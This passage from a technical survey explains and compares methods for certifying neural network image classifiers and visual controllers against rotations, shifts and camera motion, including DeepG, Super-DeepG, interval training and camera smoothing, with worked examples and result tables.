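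Suppose L = 2 in the example. If the whole range is one piece, its centre and half-width are both 0.39 radians. The line is about 0.2 below the curve at the centre, so the bound on e is −0.2 + 2 × 0.39 ≈ 0.6. Lowering the line by 0.6 would make it valid but useless. With 40 equal pieces, the half-width is about 0.01 and the allowance L·h is 0.02. The highest of the 40 bounds then exceeds the true maximum violation by at most 0.02.

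DeepG reaches the same precision with less work because it divides only the piece with the highest bound at each step. It drops a piece once its bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest violation found so far. If the slope of e has the same sign throughout a piece, the maximum lies at one end, and DeepG needs to check only that end.

For the pixel in the table, Balunović and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.02 and found a violation of 0.08. Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, a valid lower bound at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. They compute the upper bound the same way, starting from a line above the samples.

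An unlucky random choice of angles gives a line that needs a larger shift, which can make the proof fail but cannot make it certify an image incorrectly. Few samples are enough in practice. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%, Balunović and colleagues used 100 samples and certified 54.8% of images with a tolerance of 0.1, and 96.5% with a tolerance of 0.01. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised this only to 98.2%, while the time to compute the bounds rose from 1.2 to 46.1 seconds.

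### Certified, broken and undecided images

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with interval bounds on 100 random test images from each dataset, leaving out images that the network misclassified without any transformation. Both methods used the same network verifier, DeepPoly, and the same division of the range. They also attacked each image with 100 random transformations. Subtracting the broken and the certified images leaves the undecided ones:

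| Dataset and change | Broken by the attack | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG | Undecided with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, shifts of ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% | 18.0% |
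| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% |

Each row covers a different network, trained on images with that row's transformations. For CIFAR-10 rotations, the network classified 74 of the 100 images correctly. DeepG certified 65 of those and the attack broke eight, leaving one undecided. For MNIST with four combined changes, DeepG certified 34 images and the attack broke none. The other 66 may all be robust, or some may fail under a transformation that 100 random tries missed.

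Most of DeepG's advantage over intervals came from bounding the transformation as a whole, rather than from using linear bounds. Balunović and colleagues also built a version that computes linear bounds for each step of the transformation and passes them to the next. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, intervals certified no images, step-by-step linear bounds certified 14%, and DeepG certified 90%. For scaling by up to 4%, the figures were 0%, 23% and 75%.

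The pixel bounds also work with larger networks. For a residual network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG certified 91.1% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1.3% for intervals. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds per image, and the network verifier took 528 seconds.

### Why splitting the range helps

A verifier can divide a range of 60 degrees into pieces, compute a separate pair of lines to bound each pixel over each piece, and run the proof on each piece. If every proof succeeds, together they cover the whole range, because neighbouring pieces share an endpoint.

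For the pixel at (3, 1), dividing the range from 0 to 10 degrees has the following effect on the widest enclosure in any piece, in grey levels:

| Width of each piece | Interval | Gap between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 72.5 | 0.63 |
| 5° | 36.9 | 0.17 |
| 1° | 7.5 | 0.007 |

Halving a piece halves the interval but cuts the gap between the lines to about a quarter, because a smooth curve is closer to straight over a shorter range. Intervals as narrow as 0.63 grey levels would require about 120 pieces. Around a kink, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the piece's width, but finer pieces confine the kink to a smaller part of the range. Narrower pixel bounds also leave fewer neurons with an uncertain sign, so computing bounds through the network adds less slack.

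Splitting the range into smaller pieces can greatly increase the number of images certified. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on 100 handwritten digits with rotations of up to 30 degrees. It certified 86 digits with 6-degree pieces and 98 with 1-degree pieces. The network classifies only 98 of the digits correctly, so the 12 correctly classified digits that DeepG failed to certify at 6 degrees failed because the bounds were too loose.

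Each piece requires its own run of the network verifier, so this case takes 60 runs. With several parameters, the total number of pieces is the product of the numbers for each parameter. For example, dividing a range of 2 pixels into steps of 0.2 gives ten pieces for shifts in one direction and 100 for shifts in two.

### Several lines and a complete solver

When each run of the network verifier takes a lot of computation, tightening the bounds can be a better choice than splitting the range into more pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two lines on each side of a pixel's curve. At each angle, the lower bound is the higher of the two lower lines, and the upper bound is the lower of the two upper lines.

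For DeepG's example pixel, the best single line above the five samples, before any shift, is 1.02 − 0.25φ. At 0.7 radians it allows a value of 0.845, almost twice the true value of 0.44. Adding a second line, 1.665 − 1.75φ, which follows the steep part of the curve, lowers the upper bound there to 0.44.

A second line below this curve would help much less, because the curve bulges upwards and every lower line has to stay below both ends of the curve. Adding more lines brings the enclosure closer to the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve, but the enclosure can never be smaller than the hull. Batten and colleagues find that two lines help most when the curve has a single sharp bend.

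They make the lines valid by the same kind of shift as DeepG, and then pass them to VENUS, a complete solver. VENUS treats an uncertain ReLU as two cases, one in which the neuron is active and one in which it is not, so it adds no slack inside the network. The number of combinations can double with every such neuron, and Batten and colleagues stopped each run after 30 minutes. They tested 50 MNIST images without splitting the range:

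| Network and change | Proved, one line | Proved, two lines | Counterexample, one line | Counterexample, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, rotation by 5° | 26% | 28% | 74% | 72% |
| Two layers, shearing by 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 80% | 74% |
| Six layers, rotation by 15° | 0% | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| Convolutional, rotation by 10° | 20% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| Convolutional, shearing by 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

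The remaining runs ended without a result. On the convolutional network, the second line more than doubled the number of proofs. It also sped up the solver on the two larger networks, because tighter bounds let the solver finish more cases early.

The solver is exact about the network, but it searches the whole enclosure, which contains images that no shearing produces. For the two-layer network under shearing, it found counterexamples for 80% of images with one line and proofs for 26% with two. These add up to more than 100%, so if both tests used the same 50 images, at least three images had both a counterexample and a valid proof, and those counterexamples cannot be real. A counterexample therefore proves a failure only if the network also misclassifies the image produced by applying the corresponding transformation.

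Batten and colleagues also compared their method with DeepG's published results, this time with the range split into a few pieces. The figures are shares of correctly classified images:

| Dataset and change | DeepG | One line, VENUS | Two lines, VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

On CIFAR-10, almost all of the gain comes from replacing DeepPoly with VENUS. Batten and colleagues also gave the solver the constraint that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so part of that gain comes from the additional information. On MNIST, they certified three more images out of 98 by changing the solver and two more by adding the second line. The second line matters less here because each piece is so narrow that the curves are nearly straight.

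In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the same bounds to the changes in perspective caused by moving a camera in front of a flat surface.

### Intervals fast enough for training

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) returns to plain intervals but computes them extremely fast. Its Fast Geometric Verifier can therefore split the range of transformations into so many pieces that each interval becomes narrow. It takes seconds where DeepG takes hours, which is fast enough to run during training.

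The program is fast because the interpolation weights, which set how much each original pixel contributes to each output pixel, depend on the transformation and the size of the image but not on its content. The program therefore computes the range of every weight once and reuses it for all images in a batch. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, and the program stores only the others.

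Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a 3-by-3-pixel image enlarged or shrunk by up to 2%. One corner pixel has the value 0.55, its two adjacent pixels have 0.50 and 0.53, and its diagonal neighbor has 0.49. The corner's weight lies between 0.96 and 1, each adjacent pixel's weight lies between 0 and 0.02, and the diagonal neighbor's weight is at most 0.0004. Multiplying the values by their weights and adding the results gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.57 for the transformed corner pixel.

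No scaling can produce the value 0.57, because the interpolation weights add up to at most 1 and none of the four pixels is brighter than 0.55. The calculation gives 0.57 because it sets every weight to its highest value at once, although one weight can rise only when another falls. The subtraction of two pixels has the same problem, since it also ignores how the values depend on each other. The resulting error shrinks as the pieces get narrower, so the method needs many of them.

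After computing the pixel intervals, the verifier propagates them through the network. In a weighted sum, the width of the result is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A neuron that subtracts one pixel from another therefore adds the widths of their intervals, even if the true difference hardly changes. Ordinary networks contain many such neurons, so after a few layers the intervals can become too wide to prove robustness.

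### Training a network for its verifier

Yang and colleagues address this in training. For each training picture, they draw a random transformation parameter θ, such as an angle, and compute two losses. One is the ordinary loss on the picture transformed by θ. The other is the loss on the worst-case scores for the piece from θ − ν to θ + ν, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Training minimizes

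κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

Computing the worst case for every piece of the range would take too long, so training uses random pieces, which eventually cover the range. For the image classifiers, κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, while ν grows from 0 to its final value.

The same verifier gives completely different results depending on the training:

| Training method | MNIST shifts, accuracy | MNIST shifts, certified | CIFAR-10 rotation, accuracy | CIFAR-10 rotation, certified |
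|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed pictures | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Transformed pictures with adversarial pixel changes | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Transformed pictures with intervals for pixel noise | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| Intervals for the transformation itself | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

The MNIST shifts go up to 2 pixels in each direction, and the CIFAR-10 rotations go up to 10 degrees. The MNIST results are zero because the interval verifier is too imprecise for networks trained on transformed pictures with adversarial pixel changes, not because the networks fail. DeepG certified 77 of 100 digits against the same shifts for a network trained this way.

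Worst-case training discourages weights that widen the intervals, and it favours neurons whose sign stays the same throughout a piece. This makes the network easier to verify with intervals, but not necessarily with other methods, as an experiment by Balunović and colleagues shows. For the same MNIST shifts, they compared adversarial training with an older training method based on interval-like bounds for pixel noise. Both networks also trained on shifted digits:

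| | Adversarial training | Training with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered digits | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Broken by random shifts | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Certified with intervals | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Certified with DeepG | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Training with bounds raised the share of answers that the interval verifier certified from 0% to 42%, but random shifts made more of the network's answers wrong and DeepG certified fewer of them. Someone using only the interval verifier would have chosen this network, even though it did worse on the other three measures.

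The size of the pieces in training also involves a trade-off. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Yang and colleagues trained for scaling by up to 2%. Larger pieces raised certified accuracy from 9.4% to 16.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 28.5% to 25.2%. On CIFAR-10, with rotation and shearing, the largest pieces gave lower certified and ordinary accuracy than slightly smaller ones.

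With its own training, the interval method certified 94.2% of all 10,000 MNIST test digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, taking less than half a millisecond per digit. DeepG, on its adversarially trained network, certified 86 of 100 digits and took 19 seconds per digit. For CIFAR-10 rotations, each method with its own network certified 65 of the 100 images that DeepG had used, but the network trained with geometric intervals was more accurate on unaltered images (80.5% against 71.2%).

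### Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in April 2026, keeps DeepG's tight linear bounds but computes them on a graphics card. DeepG solves a separate linear program for each pixel and then refines the range step by step. Both tasks run poorly on graphics cards, which are built to perform the same operation on many numbers at once, so Super-DeepG replaces each with a fixed formula.

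The first formula relies on the fact that the best lower line always touches at least one sample. If it touched none, one could raise it slightly and reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries every sample in turn. A line through a given sample stays below the other samples if its slope is no greater than the slope to any sample on the right and no less than the slope to any sample on the left. The best slope is always either the largest or the smallest within those limits.

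In DeepG's example, the slopes from the sample at 0.1 radians to the four samples on its right are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The line through (0.1, 0.98) with the lowest slope, −0.9, is 1.07 − 0.9φ, which linear programming also finds. The program can do this for every pixel at the same time.

For the shift, Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal parts and evaluates all of them at once. To match DeepG's tolerance ε on a range of width w, it needs

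N ≥ L·w/(2ε).

With L = 2, w = 0.785 and ε = 0.02, this gives the 40 parts in the worked example. The uniform grid requires many evaluations that DeepG's search would skip, but on a graphics card this takes less time than a sequence of dependent steps. Super-DeepG also computes a separate Lipschitz constant for each part, which tightens the bounds further.

Cohen and colleagues tested the first 100 images of each dataset, using the networks of Balunović and colleagues for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The percentages are shares of all 100 images, and the times are per image:

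| Dataset and change | Right on unaltered images | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Seconds, DeepG | Seconds, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shifts of ±1 pixel in both directions | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.20 |
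| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 59% | – | 18% | – | 3.73 |

Super-DeepG certified every correctly classified digit for MNIST rotations. For CIFAR-10 rotations, it certified 65 of the 74 correctly classified images. The random attack by Balunović and colleagues caused misclassifications for eight of 74 images in the same task, so loose bounds can explain few of the nine uncertified cases. The CIFAR-10 test used only 100 images, which gives the 65% certification rate a margin of error of about nine percentage points. TSS certified 70.6% for the same range of angles, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a smoothed classifier.

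The speedup of more than 500 times on MNIST reflects the hardware as well as the method, because it compares a graphics card with a 20-core processor. Cohen and colleagues note that their DeepG times are slower than those originally published. Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds for DeepG on CIFAR-10 rotations, with the same 65% result. Compared with that time, Super-DeepG would be about 40 times as fast, rather than more than 1,200 times.

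Some of the time saved comes from using fewer samples. With ten samples instead of 1,000, Super-DeepG certified the same share of CIFAR-10 images and took 1.90 seconds instead of 7.58. The fit can be rough because the shift corrects it afterwards, and on a narrow piece almost any reasonable line is close to the curve.

### Precise bounds or more pieces

At equal piece sizes, the method of Batten and colleagues proves more than Super-DeepG. With pieces of 6 degrees for MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, it certified 91 of 100 digits, and Super-DeepG certified 86. With pieces of 1 degree, Super-DeepG reached 98:

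| Method | Width of each piece | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines with VENUS | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |

The first row comes from the published results of Batten and colleagues on a different machine, because Cohen and colleagues could not run the solver that the code requires. The table has no result for two lines at 1 degree. At that setting, the method would need 60 runs of a slow solver per image and could hardly certify more than Super-DeepG, since no sound method can certify the two digits that the network misclassifies. Super-DeepG was even faster with more pieces, because narrower pieces let it use fewer samples and subdivisions in each.

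Which method is better also depends on how the network was trained. On the networks that Yang and colleagues trained for intervals, Cohen and colleagues chose piece sizes at which both verifiers certified nearly the same share of images:

| Dataset and change | Certified by each | Piece size, intervals | Piece size, Super-DeepG | Seconds, intervals | Seconds, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
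| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 94% | 0.25° | 2° | 0.0020 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 63% | 0.0002° | 0.0125° | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 13% | 0.001° | 0.08° | 0.79 | 1.28 |

Linear bounds needed 8 to 80 times fewer pieces than interval bounds, but each piece took longer. The interval verifier was far faster on MNIST, and the times were similar on the other two datasets.

Without such training, the interval verifier certified fewer images than Super-DeepG. On the CIFAR-10 network for which Super-DeepG certified 65% of images, the interval verifier certified 6% with pieces of 0.002 degrees, 19% with pieces of 0.0002 degrees, and 23% with pieces of 0.00002 degrees. A further tenfold reduction raised the time to 443 seconds per image and certified no more. This plateau is surprising because, in exact arithmetic, the intervals shrink to single values as the pieces get narrower,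 so every image with a positive lead throughout the range should eventually pass. The plateau may be due to rounding or some detail of the software rather than to the use of intervals.

The TinyImageNet results show that training for a verifier can lower ordinary accuracy on a harder task. The network that Yang and colleagues trained for rotations has an ordinary accuracy of 26.0%, and their verifier certified 13.1% of 10,000 images. Cohen and colleagues tested a network without geometric training on 100 images. It classified 59 correctly, and they certified 18. The difference in ordinary accuracy is large, but the difference in certified accuracy is within the margin of error for 100 images, about seven and a half points. Reaching 18% required splitting the rotation range into 500 pieces of 0.02 degrees for each image, and the interval verifier ran out of memory on this network after reaching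 10%.

None of these four methods has published results for networks on the full ImageNet collection. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) report such results in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, for networks as large as ResNet152 and for vision transformers. Their method searches the transformation parameters directly, as GeoRobust does, and as it searches, it estimates how fast the network's output can change. They prove the method is sound under certain conditions. Outside those conditions, it can stop at a local minimum and report a non-robust image as robust, although they found no such error on a large set of benchmark problems.

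## Case studies in driving, flight and visual control

Cars, aircraft and robots carry cameras that move with them, so their neural networks need robustness certificates for changes in the camera's position and direction. These changes usually affect an image differently from rotating, shifting or scaling it, and proofs about them often need a model of the scene.

### How a picture changes when the camera moves

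In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f = 100 and two posts stand 1 metre to the right of the camera's path, one 5 metres ahead and the other 50, they appear 20 and 2 pixels from the centre. After the camera moves 1 metre forward, they appear at 100/4 = 25 and 100/49 = 2.04 pixels. The near post's distance from the centre grows by 25% and the far post's by 2%, so no single scaling factor produces the new image. The move may also reveal something that the near post was hiding, and the old image contains no pixels for it.

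A flat surface removes both difficulties. If everything in view lies on one known plane, such as a road, a point's position in the picture determines its distance, and nothing hides anything else. A formula called a homography then links the two views:

u′ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃)/(h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

v′ = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆)/(h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

The denominator is always 1 for rotation, scaling and shearing of a flat picture, but it varies across the picture in a homography. This keeps straight lines straight but lets parallel lines converge, like the edges of a road.

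The nine numbers form a matrix H, which Durand and colleagues compute from the camera's movement:

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its translation, and n and d are the plane's normal and distance. Only the ratio of translation to distance matters, so moving 10 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre has the same effect as moving 10 metres at a distance of 100 metres. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so the homography is exact even for scenes that aren't flat.

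Turning the camera about its viewing axis, called roll, gives an ordinary flat rotation. Turning it sideways, called yaw, does not. For f = 100 and a yaw of 5 degrees, measured from the centre of the picture:

| Output pixel | Takes its value from |
|---|---|
| (−40, 30) | (−30.2, 29.1) |
| (0, 30) | (8.7, 30.1) |
| (40, 30) | (50.5, 31.2) |

The content grows slightly on the left and shrinks on the right, which turns a square into a trapezium.

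### Pixel bounds for six camera motions

Durand and colleagues enclose each pixel's value between piecewise-linear bounds, as Batten and colleagues do for flat transformations, and pass the bounds to the complete solver VENUS. The bounds require a limit on how fast a pixel's value can change as the camera moves. This limit follows from the steepest brightness change between neighbouring pixels and the fastest movement of the source position. It does not exist where the denominator of the homography reaches zero, but for yaw this happens only beyond about 72 degrees, far outside the tested ranges.

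A list of corrections from April 2026 includes a term that was missing from this limit in the code. A limit that is too low can invalidate the bounds and therefore the proof.

They tested networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, on 100 images from each of three datasets. The third, GTSRB, contains German traffic signs. The table gives the share of images certified:

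| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down), 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward or back, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Height, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll and sideways movement gave the best results on the first two datasets. Durand and colleagues point out that, under their assumptions, these amount to a two-dimensional rotation and shear, and that training often includes such changes.

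The shear comes from treating the picture as part of the ground in front of a level camera, an assumption that suits road markings. But when a camera moves sideways, an upright sign facing it shifts in the picture without shearing. The three translation rows therefore don't describe what a car's camera would record as it passed a sign. The three rows for turns avoid this problem because they assume nothing about the scene's shape.

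The share of images certified fell quickly as the range of transformations grew. For yaw on MNIST, the method certified 76% of images up to 1 degree, 25% up to 5 degrees and none up to 10 degrees. Some of this decline may come from looser bounds, and splitting the range might make it possible to certify some of the images that failed.

The moved camera also sees new scenery at the edge of the frame, which the software has to invent. The results above use black padding. On CIFAR-10, with yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, the choice of padding made a clear difference:

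| What fills the edge | Certified |
|---|---|
| Black | 34% |
| Grey | 33% |
| Content from the opposite edge | 35% |
| Repeated edge pixels | 42% |
| Mirrored content | 42% |

At 5 degrees, all five were between 7% and 9%. None of these fillings matches what a real camera would record, so even a valid proof applies to a picture with an artificial edge. A system could avoid this problem by cropping the network's input from a larger photograph.

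### No certified traffic signs, and 178 timeouts

On the traffic signs, 178 VENUS runs reached the time limit before finding a proof or a counterexample. With 100 images and six motions, there were at most 600 runs, so at least about 30% were inconclusive. A zero in the table therefore means that VENUS proved no case, but doesn't show that every case failed. Durand and colleagues don't report the timeouts by motion, so some rows may be based on far fewer finished runs than others.

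The same problem affects one of the larger CIFAR-10 networks. For yaw, the solver certified 6 of 100 images and ran out of time on 50, so the share of robust images could be from 6% to 56% even if every counterexample was real.

A counterexample may also be an image that no camera movement produces. The benchmark runs used a tolerance of 0.01, which puts each bound about 0.01, or 2.5 of the 255 grey levels, outside the pixel's true curve. The enclosure therefore includes the original picture with every pixel changed independently by about that much. If such pixel noise can fool a network, the proof fails however little the camera moves. Durand and colleagues note that these traffic-sign networks had already proved fragile under small pixel changes in earlier competitions. That weakness alone could explain the zeros, and it would also explain why replacing the black edges with mirrored content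 changed nothing for the signs.

The traffic-sign network is small, with an input of 30 by 30 pixels, so the result says little about the networks that carmakers use.

### A runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to land or go around. The pictures come from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. They reduced each picture to 32 by 32 pixels to keep verification feasible. They counted a runway as visible if it filled more than 25 pixels and as absent if it filled less than one, and left out the cases in between.

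On unaltered test images, the classifier missed 26 of 187 visible runways and reported a runway in 36 of 469 images without one. Durand and colleagues selected images for verification from those it had classified correctly. They certified 16% of the selected images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree.

These figures look alarming, but a 10-centimetre movement hardly changes the picture. If 32 pixels span a view of 60 degrees, the focal length is about 28 pixels, and a runway 500 metres away shifts by

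28 × 0.1/500 ≈ 0.006 pixels.

A classifier that really failed under such a shift on 84% of pictures would be extremely fragile. If this test used the same tolerance as the benchmarks, slack in the bounds is a more likely cause of the 84% figure, because the slack is far larger than the change the movement makes. A turn of 1 degree is a more serious test because it shifts the picture by about half a pixel, but even there the 1% is only a lower limit on the share of robust pictures.

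Durand and colleagues trained the classifier on rotated, shifted and perspective-distorted images, but without an objective that rewards provable robustness. They name using one as the next step.

### Steering angles under a tilted camera

Yang and colleagues show how much that kind of training can change a certificate. Their driving network takes a 66-by-200-pixel road image from a public dataset by the online school Udacity and returns a steering angle. They certified it for rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction. Rotating the image reproduces the effect of a real camera rolling, and apart from the corners of the image, the match is exact for any road scene.

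A steering angle is a continuous value rather than a class, so the verifier computes an interval that contains every angle the network could return. During training, Yang and colleagues penalize the ordinary error and the distance from each end of this interval to the correct angle. Reducing these distances makes the interval both narrower and more accurate.

| Training | Average error | Average certified error | Average width of the interval |
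|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated pictures | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| The same, with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

With ordinary training, the certified interval for the steering angle ran from −90 to 90 degrees, so the certificate excluded nothing. This may only reflect the imprecision of the interval verifier, not erratic steering. Certified training gave a useful guarantee and, unlike on the image classification tasks, did not reduce accuracy compared with training on rotated pictures alone. Yang and colleagues attribute the preserved accuracy to less overfitting.

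Verification took 0.11 seconds per picture. The 8.05 degrees is an average over the test set, so the worst error on some pictures may be much larger. The certificate also treats each picture separately and doesn't show whether a car would stay in its lane.

### Smoothing over camera positions

When the scene isn't flat, a 3D model can supply the missing distances. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a dense point cloud, a list of coloured points that covers every surface in a room. Software can render the view from any camera position by finding the nearest point along each line of sight.

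Smoothing over camera positions works the same way as smoothing over angles. The classifier labels views from 1,000 random camera positions, and the Gaussian formula converts the share with the most common label into a certified distance. Unlike rotations of a flat image, two camera movements along one axis add up, because the software renders each view afresh from the point cloud.

The test set, MetaRoom, has 120 views of 20 objects in a simulated room. With a separate network for each motion, the smoothed classifiers reached:

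| Camera motion | Right on unaltered views | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Forward or back, ±10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways, ±5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Up or down, ±5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Roll, ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Pitch, ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Yaw, ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% |

Each certificate holds with 99% confidence and applies to the vote across views. To take that vote during operation, a robot would have to shake its camera or render the views from a model of its surroundings.

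Hu and colleagues also tried the vote on a real robot arm, with ten random camera positions and without certificates. They counted an answer as robust if it stayed correct at ten tested positions. Voting raised the share of robust answers for all six motions, but by at most 3.5 percentage points, or four of the 114 test views.

The follow-up, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), adds noise to the pixels instead of the camera. It takes the views from a fixed grid of camera positions and certifies a ball around each, so that together the balls cover the whole range of positions, much as TSS covers a range of angles.

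The bound for views between grid positions is new. A pixel in a rendered view shows one point of the cloud until another point takes its place, so its value changes in jumps. If the grid is fine enough, every pixel at an intermediate position has the value from one of the two neighbouring grid views. If those two views are a distance D apart, the squared distances from the intermediate view to each of them add up to at most D², so the nearer one is within D/√2. With D = 1 and pixel noise of σ = 0.5, certification requires a vote share above Φ(0.71/0.5), or about 92%, at every grid position.

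The abstract's figures of about 80% certified accuracy and 30% of the rendered frames are both relative to the earlier method, camera smoothing. For movements of 10 millimetres forward or back, pixel smoothing certified 39.2% of views, which is 80% of the 49.1% that camera smoothing certified. It needed 3,500 rendered views instead of 10,000. Without an added denoiser, pixel smoothing certified 22.3%.

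Even that comparison is biased toward pixel smoothing, because both methods used base classifiers trained for pixel noise. With networks trained on camera movements, camera smoothing had certified 81.7% over a range ten times as wide. The saving is also in rendered views, not in runs of the network. If each of the 3,500 views needs 10,000 noisy copies, as the description suggests, one certificate takes 35 million runs.

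A variant of the method needs only the points visible from one camera position, which a depth camera can supply. It assumes that no unseen point comes in front of the visible ones as the camera moves. Hu and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations, along with the difference between rendered and real images and the lack of outdoor tests.

### Controllers in a closed loop

A visual controller chooses an action from a camera image, and the action moves the system, which changes the next image. A safety proof has to cover many steps of this loop.

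In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) bound the states that an image-based neural network controller can lead to in three standard simulations: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, an arm with two joints. They start with a range of possible states, such as a first joint between 45 and 50 degrees. The two parts of the arm move differently, so no single rotation describes the whole picture. They therefore cut the picture into parts, bound the pixels of each part with DeepG, and combine the results into bounds for the full image. A network verifier uses these bounds to compute a range of possible actions, and the equations of motion then give a range of next states.

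The range of states computed at one step is the starting point for the next, so any excess carries over. If each step made the range 20% wider than necessary, after ten steps it would be about six times as wide as necessary (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). The range always contains every state that the system can reach, but eventually it also contains so many others that the analysis can't rule out a crash.

In the experiments, the ranges remained useful for several steps. They loosened fastest for Acrobot's second joint, whose position depends on both angles. Larger images tended to give looser bounds, but each image size had its own controller, so differences between the controllers may also have contributed. Bounding one observation of 100 by 100 pixels took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 for Acrobot. A step in the standard cart simulation lasts 0.02 seconds, so ten steps cover only a fifth of a second.

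The guarantee is deterministic and applies to the controller itself, without smoothing. It requires exact equations of motion and a scene that separates into known parts, which are available in a simulator but not on a real street. Estornell and colleagues say that using it on real systems would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept a weaker guarantee to handle richer scenes. They use a generative network to produce the images that belong to each state, and combine reachable ranges with statistical bounds. They tested the method on simulated aircraft landings, simulated lane following and a miniature car on a physical track. Estornell and colleagues caution that a range computed from generated images may not cover real images.

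*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses an image to compute a certified range for the camera's position and orientation. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends work on camera shifts to the actions a robot may take.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Existing aviation software standards don't fit systems whose behaviour comes from training data, and regulators are still writing rules for such systems. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper covers two levels of machine learning, with systems that assist a person at the first level and systems that cooperate with one at the second. Durand and colleagues' runway classifier would probably belong to the first level. EASA has since opened a consultation on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and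 a third level.

EASA has also begun to turn this guidance into regulation. Its proposed amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics; a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA doesn't say in its summary of the specifications whether a statistical certificate would be enough.

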